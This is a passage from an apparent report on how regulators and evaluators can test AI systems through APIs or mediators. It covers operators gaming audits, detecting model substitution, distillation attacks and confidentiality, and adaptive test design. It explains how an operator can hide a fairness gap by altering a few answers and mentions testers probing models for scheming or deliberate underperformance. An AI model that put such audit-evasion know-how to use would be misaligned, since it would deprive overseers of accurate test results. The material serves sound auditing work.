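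Updates can make test findings outdated even when both channels start out the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and its surrounding software while users change how they use it. It proposes that audit findings list the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically once those conditions fail. Between full audits, automated monitoring would check for changes in the API's behaviour and settings.

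The regulator in the credit test can do a small version of this itself by resending the same 100 applications every morning. If the scorer has no randomness, any change in those scores shows that someone has updated the system during the test. But this only monitors the tester's channel. The lender could update the live scorer without updating the test server, and the regulator's 100 scores would stay the same.

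### Operators with a reason to treat testers differently

When a regulator uses an account issued to it, the operator can identify the regulator's queries and could treat them differently from everyone else's. In a well-known precedent from the car industry, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers had uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

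*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case at Meta, whose Ad Library lets regulators and researchers search for fraudulent advertisements. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, repeatedly run the same searches itself and deleted the scam ads it found. As a result, the library made Meta's advertising as a whole look better than it was. The Ad Library is a database rather than an AI model, but regulators who searched it directly still got misleading results.

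An operator can pass a fairness test by changing very few answers. If an auditor sends 400 applications to a system that approves or rejects them, half from women and half from men, each altered decision moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. The operator can therefore hide a 1-point gap by altering two answers. Godinot and colleagues also tried a larger test, sending 6,750 queries to a model trained on credit-card default data. The gap between men and women was 2.8 points, and by their formula, hiding half of it takes about 38 altered answers. The number is lower if one group is small, because each answer then has more effect on that group's rate.

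### Comparing the tester's channel with the public one

The obvious remedy is to test the product in ordinary use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, studied auditors who check an API's answers against data from the operator's public website. They call a rule that links the two sources a proxy. If the API and the website should return identical data, the proxy is perfect and any difference is suspicious. If the website's data is unrelated to the API's answers, the auditor cannot detect manipulation.

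They also proved that when the website data are good enough to verify every API answer, those data can also replace the API, given enough queries. An auditor who needs the API therefore can't fully verify its answers. The API can still save a lot of work, since websites limit how fast anyone can query them and often lack the details an auditor wants.

A later revision of the paper simulates the more realistic case of an imperfect proxy. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. On the simulated public side, women received a positive prediction only 24% as often as men, far below the 80% the auditor required. On the API, the operator turned some of the women's negative predictions into positive ones, and at 32% the API alone appeared to meet the standard. To compare the two sources, the auditor guessed each person's sex from their first name and was right 94.2% of the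 time. When it spent 127 of its 750 queries on these comparisons, it caught the manipulation 70% of the time, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest operator.

Using more queries for comparisons improves detection but leaves fewer for measuring the bias. If the proxy is too unreliable, extra queries don't help. The auditor also has to measure the proxy's accuracy independently, because an operator that supplied the figure could choose one that made its manipulation look like ordinary error.

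In the credit test, the regulator could begin by comparing approval rates. If the true rates are *p*₁ in one channel and *p*₂ in the other, the number of applications it needs in each channel is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the lender approves 70% of applicants in its public channel and 74% in the regulator's, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4024 ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,000 applications per channel. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 290 per channel, and a 1-point difference about 33,000.

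The regulator can easily send 2,000 applications through the API, but doing the same through the lender's public channel is hard because invented people would probably fail its identity checks. The regulator could use real applicants' results instead, but it would then have to make sure that the applicants in the two channels were alike. Even if overall approval rates match, the two channels can treat women differently. To detect a 4-point difference between the channels in the gap between men's and women's approval rates, the regulator would need about 8,000 applications per channel, half from each sex.

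Resubmitting the same forms is much cheaper if the scorer always gives the same answer. The regulator can ask a random sample of recent customers for their forms and decisions, then send those forms through the API. If the approval rates for the lender's customers differ by 4 points between the channels, at least 4% of the individual decisions must differ. With 75 customers, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is

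1 − 0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.95.

A mismatch gives the regulator a specific case to ask about, which is more useful than an unexplained difference between two averages. It doesn't prove deceit, because the lender may have updated its scorer after the original decision. A fair sample is also hard to get, as customers who agree to take part may not be typical.

### Detecting manipulation from the answers alone

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing queries well is of limited help in catching manipulation when an auditor has no public channel to compare. In the paper's set-up, the operator answers honestly during the audit and switches to another model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the queries the auditor has already sent, because the auditor could send them again, but it can answer any other query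 differently.

Godinot and colleagues proved that if the operator's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing queries does better than picking them at random. The regulator can't infer from one applicant's score how the operator would treat another. A lender with such a model could keep the regulator's 2,000 scores unchanged and change the score of every other possible applicant. Real models are less flexible, because they have to make sensible predictions about new applicants to be useful. But in experiments with common types of model for tabular data, the more flexible ones were harder to audit reliably. They conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access.

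An auditor can also detect altered answers by using cases whose correct answers it already knows, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) do in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. An operator that alters its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor flags any operator that makes more errors than a competent model should. The cases have to stay secret, because an operator that knows what the auditor will accept as competent can always find answers that look both competent and fair.

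The results were mixed even with secret cases. In experiments using census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, operators could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 prevented this in only one of four set-ups, where the task was to detect whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Good models make few errors on this easy task, so a few extra ones stand out. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, and even an honest lender's model makes many mistakes, which would probably make altered decisions easier to hide.

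Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose a method designed to keep the operator from knowing which answers the auditor will check. The operator and auditor first agree on a large set of applications. The operator runs all of them and commits to its answers. The auditor then collects the answers to a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. To pass by altering answers, an operator has to alter them throughout the large set, and it has to alter more than would be enough on average in case the sample is unfavorable.

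To catch the alterations, the auditor includes some check queries whose true answers it already knows, for example from the operator's public service. If the operator alters *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* check queries has a probability *q* of looking like an ordinary query, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

With two altered answers out of 400, 50 check queries and *q* = 0.8, the chance of detection is only 18%. Hiding the sample often roughly doubled that chance in experiments on credit-card defaults, predictions of reoffending and hate speech. It helped little with the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the set and the operator had to alter few answers. The method is practical, since reading one answer from a small database takes about a millisecond.

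Because the operator runs the whole set itself, this method would work with a mediator as well as an API. But it depends on the auditor having some true answers from elsewhere. Otherwise, the operator could run the entire set on a different model, and the private retrieval would return that model's answers.

### Telling which language model an API serves

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of checking whether an API runs the language model its provider advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the API's answers with those of a trusted copy. In their main simulations, they sent each source 25 prompts, about ten times per prompt, and measured whether answers from different sources differed more than answers from the same source. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantised or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the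 time. It detected all swaps between unrelated models.

"Model Equality Testing", by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, reports tests run in the summer of 2024 on 31 commercial endpoints, where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been. Quantisation or a wrongly implemented setting could cause such differences, so they don't show that the companies were cheating, but only two of the nine had disclosed changes of this kind. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider learned the results before publication.

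Cai and colleagues found the task harder. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, but accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Standard benchmarks were also little help, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. When they repeated Gao's test on smaller models, it caught fewer than 20% of the quantised versions. It did better with larger models, but fell to chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version.

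Outputs can differ even when a provider serves the model it advertises. Cai and colleagues turned off randomness in two models and sent 100 queries to commercial APIs and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed. A test that treated every mismatch as evidence of substitution would therefore also flag providers that hadn't substituted anything.

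*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a different comparison, which also considers providers that substitute another model for only some queries. The tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and ranks it among answers from a local copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The local copy must also give the probability of each token, so outsiders can't use the test on a model whose weights the developer keeps secret.

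*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most practical method so far, which needs only text. The researchers designed it for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random, a language model picks some more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The tester sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the frequency of each answer with results from a trusted source. The researchers tried this on 16 current models from ten families, substituting each model for every other in turn. For the four models they costed, a 250-query test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

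These results cover complete swaps between different models, which are easier to detect than quantisation. The test could also flag the right model if its settings had changed, and it can't distinguish that from a swap. It also needs a trusted source of answers, which for a closed model is the developer's own API. The method can therefore expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the developer serves testers and customers the same model.

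A tester could adapt it for that purpose by comparing its special account with an ordinary customer account on the same API. Sending 250 queries through each would be a cheap first check. Both accounts would need the same settings, and the developer must not be able to link the customer account to the tester. A match would suggest that both accounts reach the same system for those five prompts, but it would not show this for the dangerous or sensitive questions that the tester cares about.

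### Models with no public version

All these comparisons require a released model, but developers often give evaluators a model before its release, and some models never leave the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally. The tester of an unreleased model depends entirely on the channel it has been given, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a tester can't fully verify an API it has to rely on.

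If the developer later releases the model, the tester can repeat part of the test on the public version. Similar results would be good evidence that the earlier access was genuine. Different results would be harder to interpret, because developers often keep training a model or change its safeguards between the test and the release. The tester would need a dated list of those changes to tell whether the difference came from an ordinary revision or a misleading test.

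If a model is used only inside the company, evidence that employees use the tested version has to come from inside the company. On-site evaluators could check deployment records and ask the staff who use the model which version they run. A commitment to a fingerprint of the tested model would also help, provided that someone can check that fingerprint on the machines where employees use the model.

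Direct querying still helps in such cases, because no mediator can drop rows or pick the best of several runs. An operator that wants to alter the answers has to set up the channel to do so beforehand, which takes more planning than editing a spreadsheet and is more likely to leave traces or involve an employee who objects. But the tester has to rely on the operator to say which version is answering and whether anyone else gets it, just as it would with a mediator. A regulator with 75 customers' forms and decisions could use them to check either arrangement in the same way. For a credit scorer that is already in use, good comparison data may matter more than who sends the queries.

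## Whose secrets each arrangement exposes

Testing puts both sides' secrets at risk. A system's answers contain information about how it works, and a tester's questions show what the test is looking for. Operators who ask for a mediator usually want to protect their own secrets, but a mediator protects those less than they might expect.

### Copying a credit scorer

The simplest scorers are the easiest to copy. Many lenders use logistic regression, which multiplies each field *x* on the form by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant β, and converts the total into a probability of repayment, *p*. Anyone can reverse the conversion:

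ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + β.

Each answer therefore gives the person who sent the form one equation. If the form has 20 numerical fields, the model has 21 unknowns, so 21 sufficiently varied applications are enough to work it out completely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that this attack affected every commercial prediction service they investigated.

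The regulator's test has 2,000 applications. If the lender uses logistic regression and returns exact scores, that is many times more than the regulator would need to reconstruct the model. A mediator would not prevent this, because the attack works with queries written in advance.

Decision trees take more work to copy. Applicants who end up on the same branch get the same confidence value, so a copier can change one field at a time and see where the value changes. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to copy a tree trained on German credit data in under 11 minutes, with 1,150 queries, which is fewer than the credit test needs. The copy matched the original on every input they tried. They had trained the original themselves on a commercial service rather than copying a lender's model. A mediator would make this method harder to use because each query depends on earlier answers, but the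 regulator could still train a rougher copy on the 2,000 forms and scores.

The lender could protect its model by returning only the 1,000 gaps between paired scores, not the scores themselves. If the score is the total in the equation above, all the other fields cancel out within each pair, so the regulator can learn only the weight on sex. But the regulator could no longer compare individual scores with the ones in customers' letters. Returning the gaps would still be better than returning only decisions, without probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying some kinds of model takes up to 100 times as many queries when a service returns only decisions, but this would ruin the credit test, since a 10-point gap often leaves the decision unchanged.

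Someone who knows the weights can also work out what to write on the form. If being employed adds 30 points compared with being self-employed, a loan broker could tell clients to describe their work differently. Finding this out may take only two applications that differ in the employment field, so gaming a scorer needs far fewer queries than copying it. An applicant who pays off a loan to raise the score becomes a safer borrower, but one who invents an employer gets a higher score without becoming safer, so the harm depends on how well the lender checks its forms.

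### Copying a language model

Copiers use distillation for models with hundreds of billions of weights, because nobody can solve equations for that many. They send a stronger model many prompts, save the answers and train their own model to imitate them. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further, much larger campaigns.

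| Activity | Queries or exchanges | Compared with the credit test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the German credit tree | 1,150 | 0.6 times |
| The credit test | 2,000 | – |
| DeepSeek's campaign, reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 | 75 times |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 200 times |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 11,500 times |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 75,500 times |

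Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with these companies. But the US government has made similar accusations. A joint cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

By these standards, a test of a few thousand questions yields far too little data to copy a language model. But the margin is narrower than the table suggests. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Tests of agents also use many exchanges. If a tester sets 500 tasks and the agent needs 300 exchanges for each, the total is 150,000, about as many as DeepSeek's earlier campaign collected.

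Copiers particularly want the model's written reasoning, which Claude now summarises before responding. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. But testers want the reasoning too, and OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to it so they could look for scheming or for a model deliberately doing badly on a test. A mediator who returned the same reasoning would expose as much as direct access does.

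Defences against copying can also interfere with tests. The three US agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities, and many benchmarks fit that description. A company can exempt a tester's registered account, but not an ordinary customer account that the tester has opened secretly for comparison. If the two accounts gave different answers, the tester might wrongly conclude that the company was cheating.

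Output probabilities can reveal part of a model's design even if no one copies the model. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others on this. A language model's last step typically turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. However many prompts someone sends, the lists of scores can contain only about *h* independent patterns. Counting the patterns therefore reveals *h*, one measure of the model's size. An operator can prevent this, with or without a mediator, by giving testers only text and not the probabilities.

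### How the RUSI taskforce ranks the risks

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, convened a taskforce on how AI companies can let outside evaluators work with their frontier models securely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) present the results in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drawing on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project, though the paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

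The taskforce identified seven categories of risk and treated weaponisation as an outcome that could follow from them. Its matrix rates how much each of three types of access (queries and two deeper types) contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and a low rating means it contributes only slightly or indirectly.

| Risk | Queries and outputs | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
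|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including by distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
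| Credential compromise, such as a stolen login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts the test) | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Outcome: weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that query access carries some of the lowest overall risk and permission to change the model's internals carries the most. Their ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative, and many of the incidents they cite did not involve outside testers. They considered only closed frontier models and left out testing by regulators, so the ratings don't apply directly to the lender.

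Jailbreaks are the only risk rated high for queries. Once a model is public, every customer can look for jailbreaks, so a tester adds little to that risk. Testers add more risk before release, especially if their job is to attack the safeguards, because they may end up with a list of attacks that work.

### What a mediator withholds

The tester gets the outputs with or without a mediator, but a mediator can withhold the account, further queries, the freedom to explore, and any other use of an unreleased model.

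A tester without an account has no login that a thief could steal or that anyone could keep using after the test. With direct access, an operator can reduce these risks, but not eliminate them, by requiring a hardware security key and closing the account automatically. The RUSI taskforce recommends both measures.

A mediator also limits the number of queries to those in the file, but an API can enforce a limit just as well. A cap of 50,000 exchanges with a language model would cover many question sets and is a third of the number in DeepSeek's earlier campaign. No cap would be useful for a simple credit scorer, because the regulator needs more queries to test it than someone else would need to copy it.

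Mediation has a clearer advantage when an operator worries that a tester might stray beyond the scope of the test. The mediator can read every question before running it and reject any that seems designed to extract the model's reasoning or attack its safeguards. With an API, the operator may notice such a question only in the logs, after the tester has the answer. But an operator that can reject questions can also steer the test away from a weakness. The tester should therefore publish how many questions were rejected and why, if the contract allows it.

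Developers sometimes give testers an unreleased model that answers harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. This would be much harder through a mediator who reads the prompts. Vetting testers and restricting who can use the model also help. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

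On-site access can protect the operator's outputs better than a mediator does. The regulator's staff could sit at a terminal in the lender's office, choose their queries freely and leave with only the 1,000 gaps, not the full list of scores. The lender would have to provide a room and a supervisor, but the regulator could examine individual scores on site and follow up on anything odd.

Confidentiality agreements have to cover whatever the tester takes away. For the credit scorer, they are the main protection under either arrangement, because 2,000 exact scores may be enough to copy it. A regulator has little reason to compete with the lender, so the lender's main worry is a leak. The taskforce's suggestions include rules for how evaluators store transcripts, a duty to destroy the data afterwards and a check on the evaluator's security before it gets access. All three make as much sense when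 the tester receives a file from a mediator.

### The tester's questions

A mediator gets the tester's questions before the run, so the operator has time to prepare. The lender could open the regulator's file, see that each pair differs only in sex, and retrain its scorer without the sex field, which would guarantee a pass. To prevent this, the regulator can require the lender to commit to its scorer before receiving the file.

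With language models, the questions may also end up in the training data. A model trained on the questions and their answers can repeat the answers without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. This can happen by accident, for example if an engineer saves the questions in a folder that a colleague later uses for training.

Direct querying also reveals the questions to the operator, because they have to reach its servers to be answered. The operator sees them too late to retrain for that run, but in time for the next one. Anthropic reports that Xiaomi saved its users' full requests and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. It also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A tester who had sent secret questions to Moonshot's Kimi model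 could have exposed them to two companies, and might have been testing Claude without knowing it.

Middlemen add to the exposure. Anthropic found that some services that resell access to Claude save their users' exchanges and sell them to AI developers. Testers with secret questions should avoid resellers, even cheaper ones. Epoch AI's decision to run DeepSeek's model on another company's servers was sensible for the same reason, but testers can do this only if the developer has released the weights.

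A leak matters more when the questions are harder to replace. The regulator can generate 1,000 new pairs in an afternoon, so it loses little if the lender keeps the old ones. Experts may need months to write a set of research-level mathematics problems. Testers can withhold the answers under either arrangement, but a company could still hire experts to solve the problems.

The regulator can also use decoys to hide what it is testing for. Alongside the 1,000 pairs that differ in sex, it could send 1,000 pairs that differ in age, 1,000 that differ in postcode and so on, so that the lender can't tell which field is under investigation. But the regulator would learn more about how the scorer works from the extra answers, so the lender might reasonably object.

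### Zero data retention

Some companies offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after the system has responded. OpenAI says it has provided this to outside testers "where needed".

The promise reduces the risk that test questions will end up in training data or that staff will read them later. The questions still pass through the company's computers in readable form, and software may examine them, for example to block dangerous requests. The tester can't easily check that the company has kept its word, though the risk of lawsuits and lost customers is a good deterrent against breaking it. With a mediator, the nearest equivalent is a promise to delete the tester's file, which may by then be on several people's computers.

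Deleting the queries also makes it harder for the operator to protect itself. The taskforce's defences include reviewing logs of testers' sessions for signs of theft and checking their queries for patterns that suggest capability reconstruction.

As a compromise, the tester could keep the full record and send the operator a cryptographic commitment to it at the end of each day. The operator would keep only the commitments and a count of the queries. If they later disagreed about the test, the tester could show the record to someone they both trusted. A record edited after the fact would no longer match the commitments, and any missing queries would show up against the operator's count. This wouldn't alert the operator to copying while the test was running, so it suits testers whom the operator has already vetted.

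### Classified test material

Some tests of what a model knows about weapons may involve classified material, which governments generally allow only people with security clearance to handle, and only on approved computers. The tester can't send such questions through an ordinary API or give them to a mediator who lacks clearance. The company could seek clearance for an employee, but the computers running the model would also need approval. The employee would have to keep the questions secret from colleagues, including those responsible for fixing any problems the test found.

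A tester can sometimes keep classified information from both the company and its mediator by asking unclassified questions and having cleared experts mark the answers on the government's own computers. This works only if the questions themselves don't hint at the classified information.

If the questions are secret, the model has to run somewhere both sides accept. This could be an approved facility at the company, the government's machines, or secure hardware that hides each side's files from the other. Running it on government machines protects the questions best but requires the company to hand over the model's weights. Even then, the government may be able to tell the company only that the model failed, because the answers could be as sensitive as the questions.

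### Who controls publication

Sending the queries doesn't give a tester control over publishing the results. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. The testers may use their work for research and academic publication, but only non-commercially. They need OpenAI's advance written permission to disclose its confidential information, and its written approval of the text before publication.

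The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs and any work the tester produces by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public still can't use it on the date the tester proposes to publish, and this rule applies to each version separately. So a tester who examined an early version that OpenAI never released would need permission to publish the results even after a later version came out. The terms of the agreement are confidential too.

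Under the terms in another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't cover non-commercial research results that come from a publicly available version. Testers may also disclose what a law or court requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that payment never depends on the results.

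OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But the excerpts set no deadline for a decision and do not limit the reasons for refusing. A company with those powers could delay an unwelcome finding until after the model's release without disputing it. Meta promised the academics in its 2020 election studies that it would not block papers because of their findings, which gave them better protection on this point.

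A fairer contract would let the company remove specific secrets within a fixed period, but not withhold the result. The tester could report how many passages the company had removed. In the credit test, the regulator could announce that sex changed the score by more than 10 points in 40 of the 1,000 pairs, without revealing how the scorer weighs income or debts. Under terms like OpenAI's, the regulator would need written approval to publish even that count if the lender had not yet released the scorer.

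## Whether a test that adapts to earlier answers can be mediated

Krafft, Hauer and Zweig rule out a mediator for adversarial testing, in which the tester searches for inputs that make the system go wrong. In the credit test, this means searching for the applicants whose scores change most when only their sex changes. The tester first sends made-up applications and uses the answers to train a substitute model that imitates the lender's scorer. It then adjusts the applications based on the answers, sends them again and improves the substitute. Because the tester can inspect the substitute, it can work out which applications should make the real scorer go wrong and try them on it.

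A search that adapts to earlier answers may take hundreds or thousands of iterations, so Krafft, Hauer and Zweig conclude that the test code must be able to query the system directly.

Fuzz testing, which software engineers use to find inputs that crash a program, adapts in the same way. To look for bias, the tester starts with random pairs of applications and repeatedly alters those with large score gaps to find even larger gaps. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig class fuzzing as a way of choosing test cases, so they don't ask whether a mediator could run it. They mention it as a source of cases for metamorphic and differential testing, both of which they consider suitable for a mediator. But if the cases come from fuzzing the lender's own scorer, these tests have the same problem as adversarial testing.

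### Trading rounds for queries

Suppose the lender rejects anyone whose income is below a cutoff, and the regulator knows that the cutoff is one of 1,024 possible values. The regulator can ask about an applicant whose income is in the middle of that range, and the lender's decision shows which half contains the cutoff. Each further answer halves the range, so ten queries are enough. But each query depends on the previous answer, so the search takes ten rounds.

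In a fixed test, the regulator would have to ask about every value but one, which takes 1,023 queries. With two rounds, it can send 31 evenly spaced queries to narrow the range to 32 values, then 31 more to find the cutoff. The last column of the table is based on an assumed two working days per round, during which the regulator sends a file, the technician runs it, and the regulator works out what to ask next.

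| Rounds | Queries needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 2 |
| 2 | 62 | 4 |
| 3 | 28 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, proved that no method can do much better. The number of queries needed to find an item in a sorted list of *n* items in *k* rounds grows in proportion to *k* × *n*^(1/*k*). Most of the reduction in queries comes from adding the second round.

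At two working days a round, 1,000 rounds would take about eight years. The obstacle to mediation is therefore the number of rounds, which a tester can often reduce. For example, independent searches can share rounds. If the regulator wants the cutoffs for 100 kinds of applicant, each as a woman and as a man, it can run all 200 searches at the same time. That takes 2,000 queries in ten rounds, 12,400 in two rounds or 204,600 in one. Even 204,600 queries are a small job for a credit scorer, though they could be very expensive with a large language model.

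The regulator can also fuzz in batches, sending 40 altered versions of a pair at once, keeping the one with the largest gap and altering that one next. If ten such steps widen the gap from 4 points to 40, the search uses 400 pairs but only ten rounds.

This kind of compression has limits. *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (Canonne and Gur, 2017) considers tests of systems that answer only yes or no. A fixed test can replace an adaptive test of *q* queries if it includes every question the adaptive test might ask. There is one possible first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions and so on, for a total of 2^*q* − 1. Replacing 10 adaptive queries this way takes 1,023 fixed ones, and replacing 30 takes more than a billion.

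Canonne and Gur also proved that losing a single round can greatly increase the number of queries a tester needs. Their proof uses a puzzle that works like a row of numbered drawers, each containing the number of another drawer. A tester with enough rounds to follow the chain one drawer at a time has to open only a few. With one round too few, the tester has to open a number of drawers proportional to the length of the row. They admit that this example is arguably contrived, but they found a weaker version of the effect in a well-studied problem about networks. A conversation with a language model is somewhat similar, because a tester can't write a sensible third message before reading the second reply.

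### What adapting saves in a fairness audit

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples it wants answers for. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) applies this idea to measuring the gap between two groups' approval rates. An auditor who picks applications at random needs a number proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. Measuring the gap this way to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes up to about 38,000 applications.

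The auditor can do better if it knows that the lender uses a linear model, which adds up weighted fields and compares the total with a threshold. If the fields also follow bell curves within each group, the auditor can run a binary search on each field, like the one for the income cutoff. By Yan and Zhang's formulas, a model with 20 fields would take roughly 1,200 queries.

The adaptive method uses far fewer queries but needs many rounds. Even if all the searches ran in parallel, they would take about 28 rounds, or 56 working days through the mediator, while the 38,000 random applications would take one round. Since a credit scorer's answers cost almost nothing, the regulator would do better to send the random applications. In this example, the adaptive method would also start with values more than 100,000 standard deviations from the average, which a loan application form would probably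 reject.

Adapting a test to earlier answers may not save many queries when the model is flexible. Yan and Zhang proved that every sufficiently flexible type of model includes cases where no strategy does much better than random sampling. This is a worst-case result, so an auditor might still do better with a particular lender.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method in which the auditor asks about applicants from different groups together and learns only how their outcomes compare. The auditor chooses each comparison to settle a question that earlier answers left open. On data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Regulators are unlikely to need that much precision. A more useful benefit is that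 the auditor sees far fewer individual outcomes, which makes the model harder to copy. A person or program on the lender's side would have to make the comparisons before passing them on. A mediator would be well suited to this, except that the method takes many rounds.

Adapting also does little to help find an isolated fault. Suppose the scorer mishandles one rare combination of fields, which occurs in one of every 1,000 random applications, and treats all other applicants normally. A normal score gives no clue to where the fault is, so the regulator can only keep trying. With 3,000 random applications, the chance of hitting the fault at least once is

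1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

When a fault is isolated, extra rounds help only because the regulator can stop once it finds the fault. Brânzei and colleagues calculated this saving for a search through an unsorted list of *n* items. One round takes about *n* queries, two rounds take three-quarters of that on average, and unlimited rounds take half. A mediator can therefore look for isolated faults almost as well as a tester with direct access. Adaptive searches are worth the extra rounds when near misses help locate the fault, as when a gap grows gradually from one applicant to the next.

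### Handing over the search

The test code has to query the system, but it doesn't have to run on the tester's computer. The regulator could write a program that contains its search rules, and the lender's technician could run it inside the lender's network. If the scorer takes a tenth of a second to answer, 1,000 rounds of one query each would take under two minutes. The two organisations would need only one exchange, in which the regulator sends the program and gets back the results. A mediator can therefore carry out adversarial testing, but has to run a program instead of submitting a file of queries.

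The lender also benefits from this arrangement because the individual scores stay on its machines, as does any substitute model the program trains. Only the agreed results leave, such as the 20 pairs with the largest gaps. A regulator that ran the same search through an API would have a working imitation of the scorer.

EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined tried something similar, but their program didn't adapt, and it examined a language model's training data instead of the model. The evaluator wrote the program and tested it on mock data with the same layout as the real data. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on more than 200,000 documents and inspected the results before releasing a summary. The program searched for documents about three biological agents, which the team chose because they were relatively harmless. Of the documents it flagged, 79% were relevant for one agent,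 a soil bacterium, but only 11% were for RSV, a respiratory virus. The evaluator couldn't read the false matches to find out why, because it didn't receive the documents. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators must check how well a program works before they send it.

This advice matters even more for an adaptive program, because a mistake affects the queries that follow. If the first query in the ten-step income search times out and the program records a rejection, it may search the wrong half of the range and waste the other nine queries. In a fixed test, the same error would spoil only one row. If each answer independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, the search would go wrong 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 1%, but would take 30 queries instead of ten.

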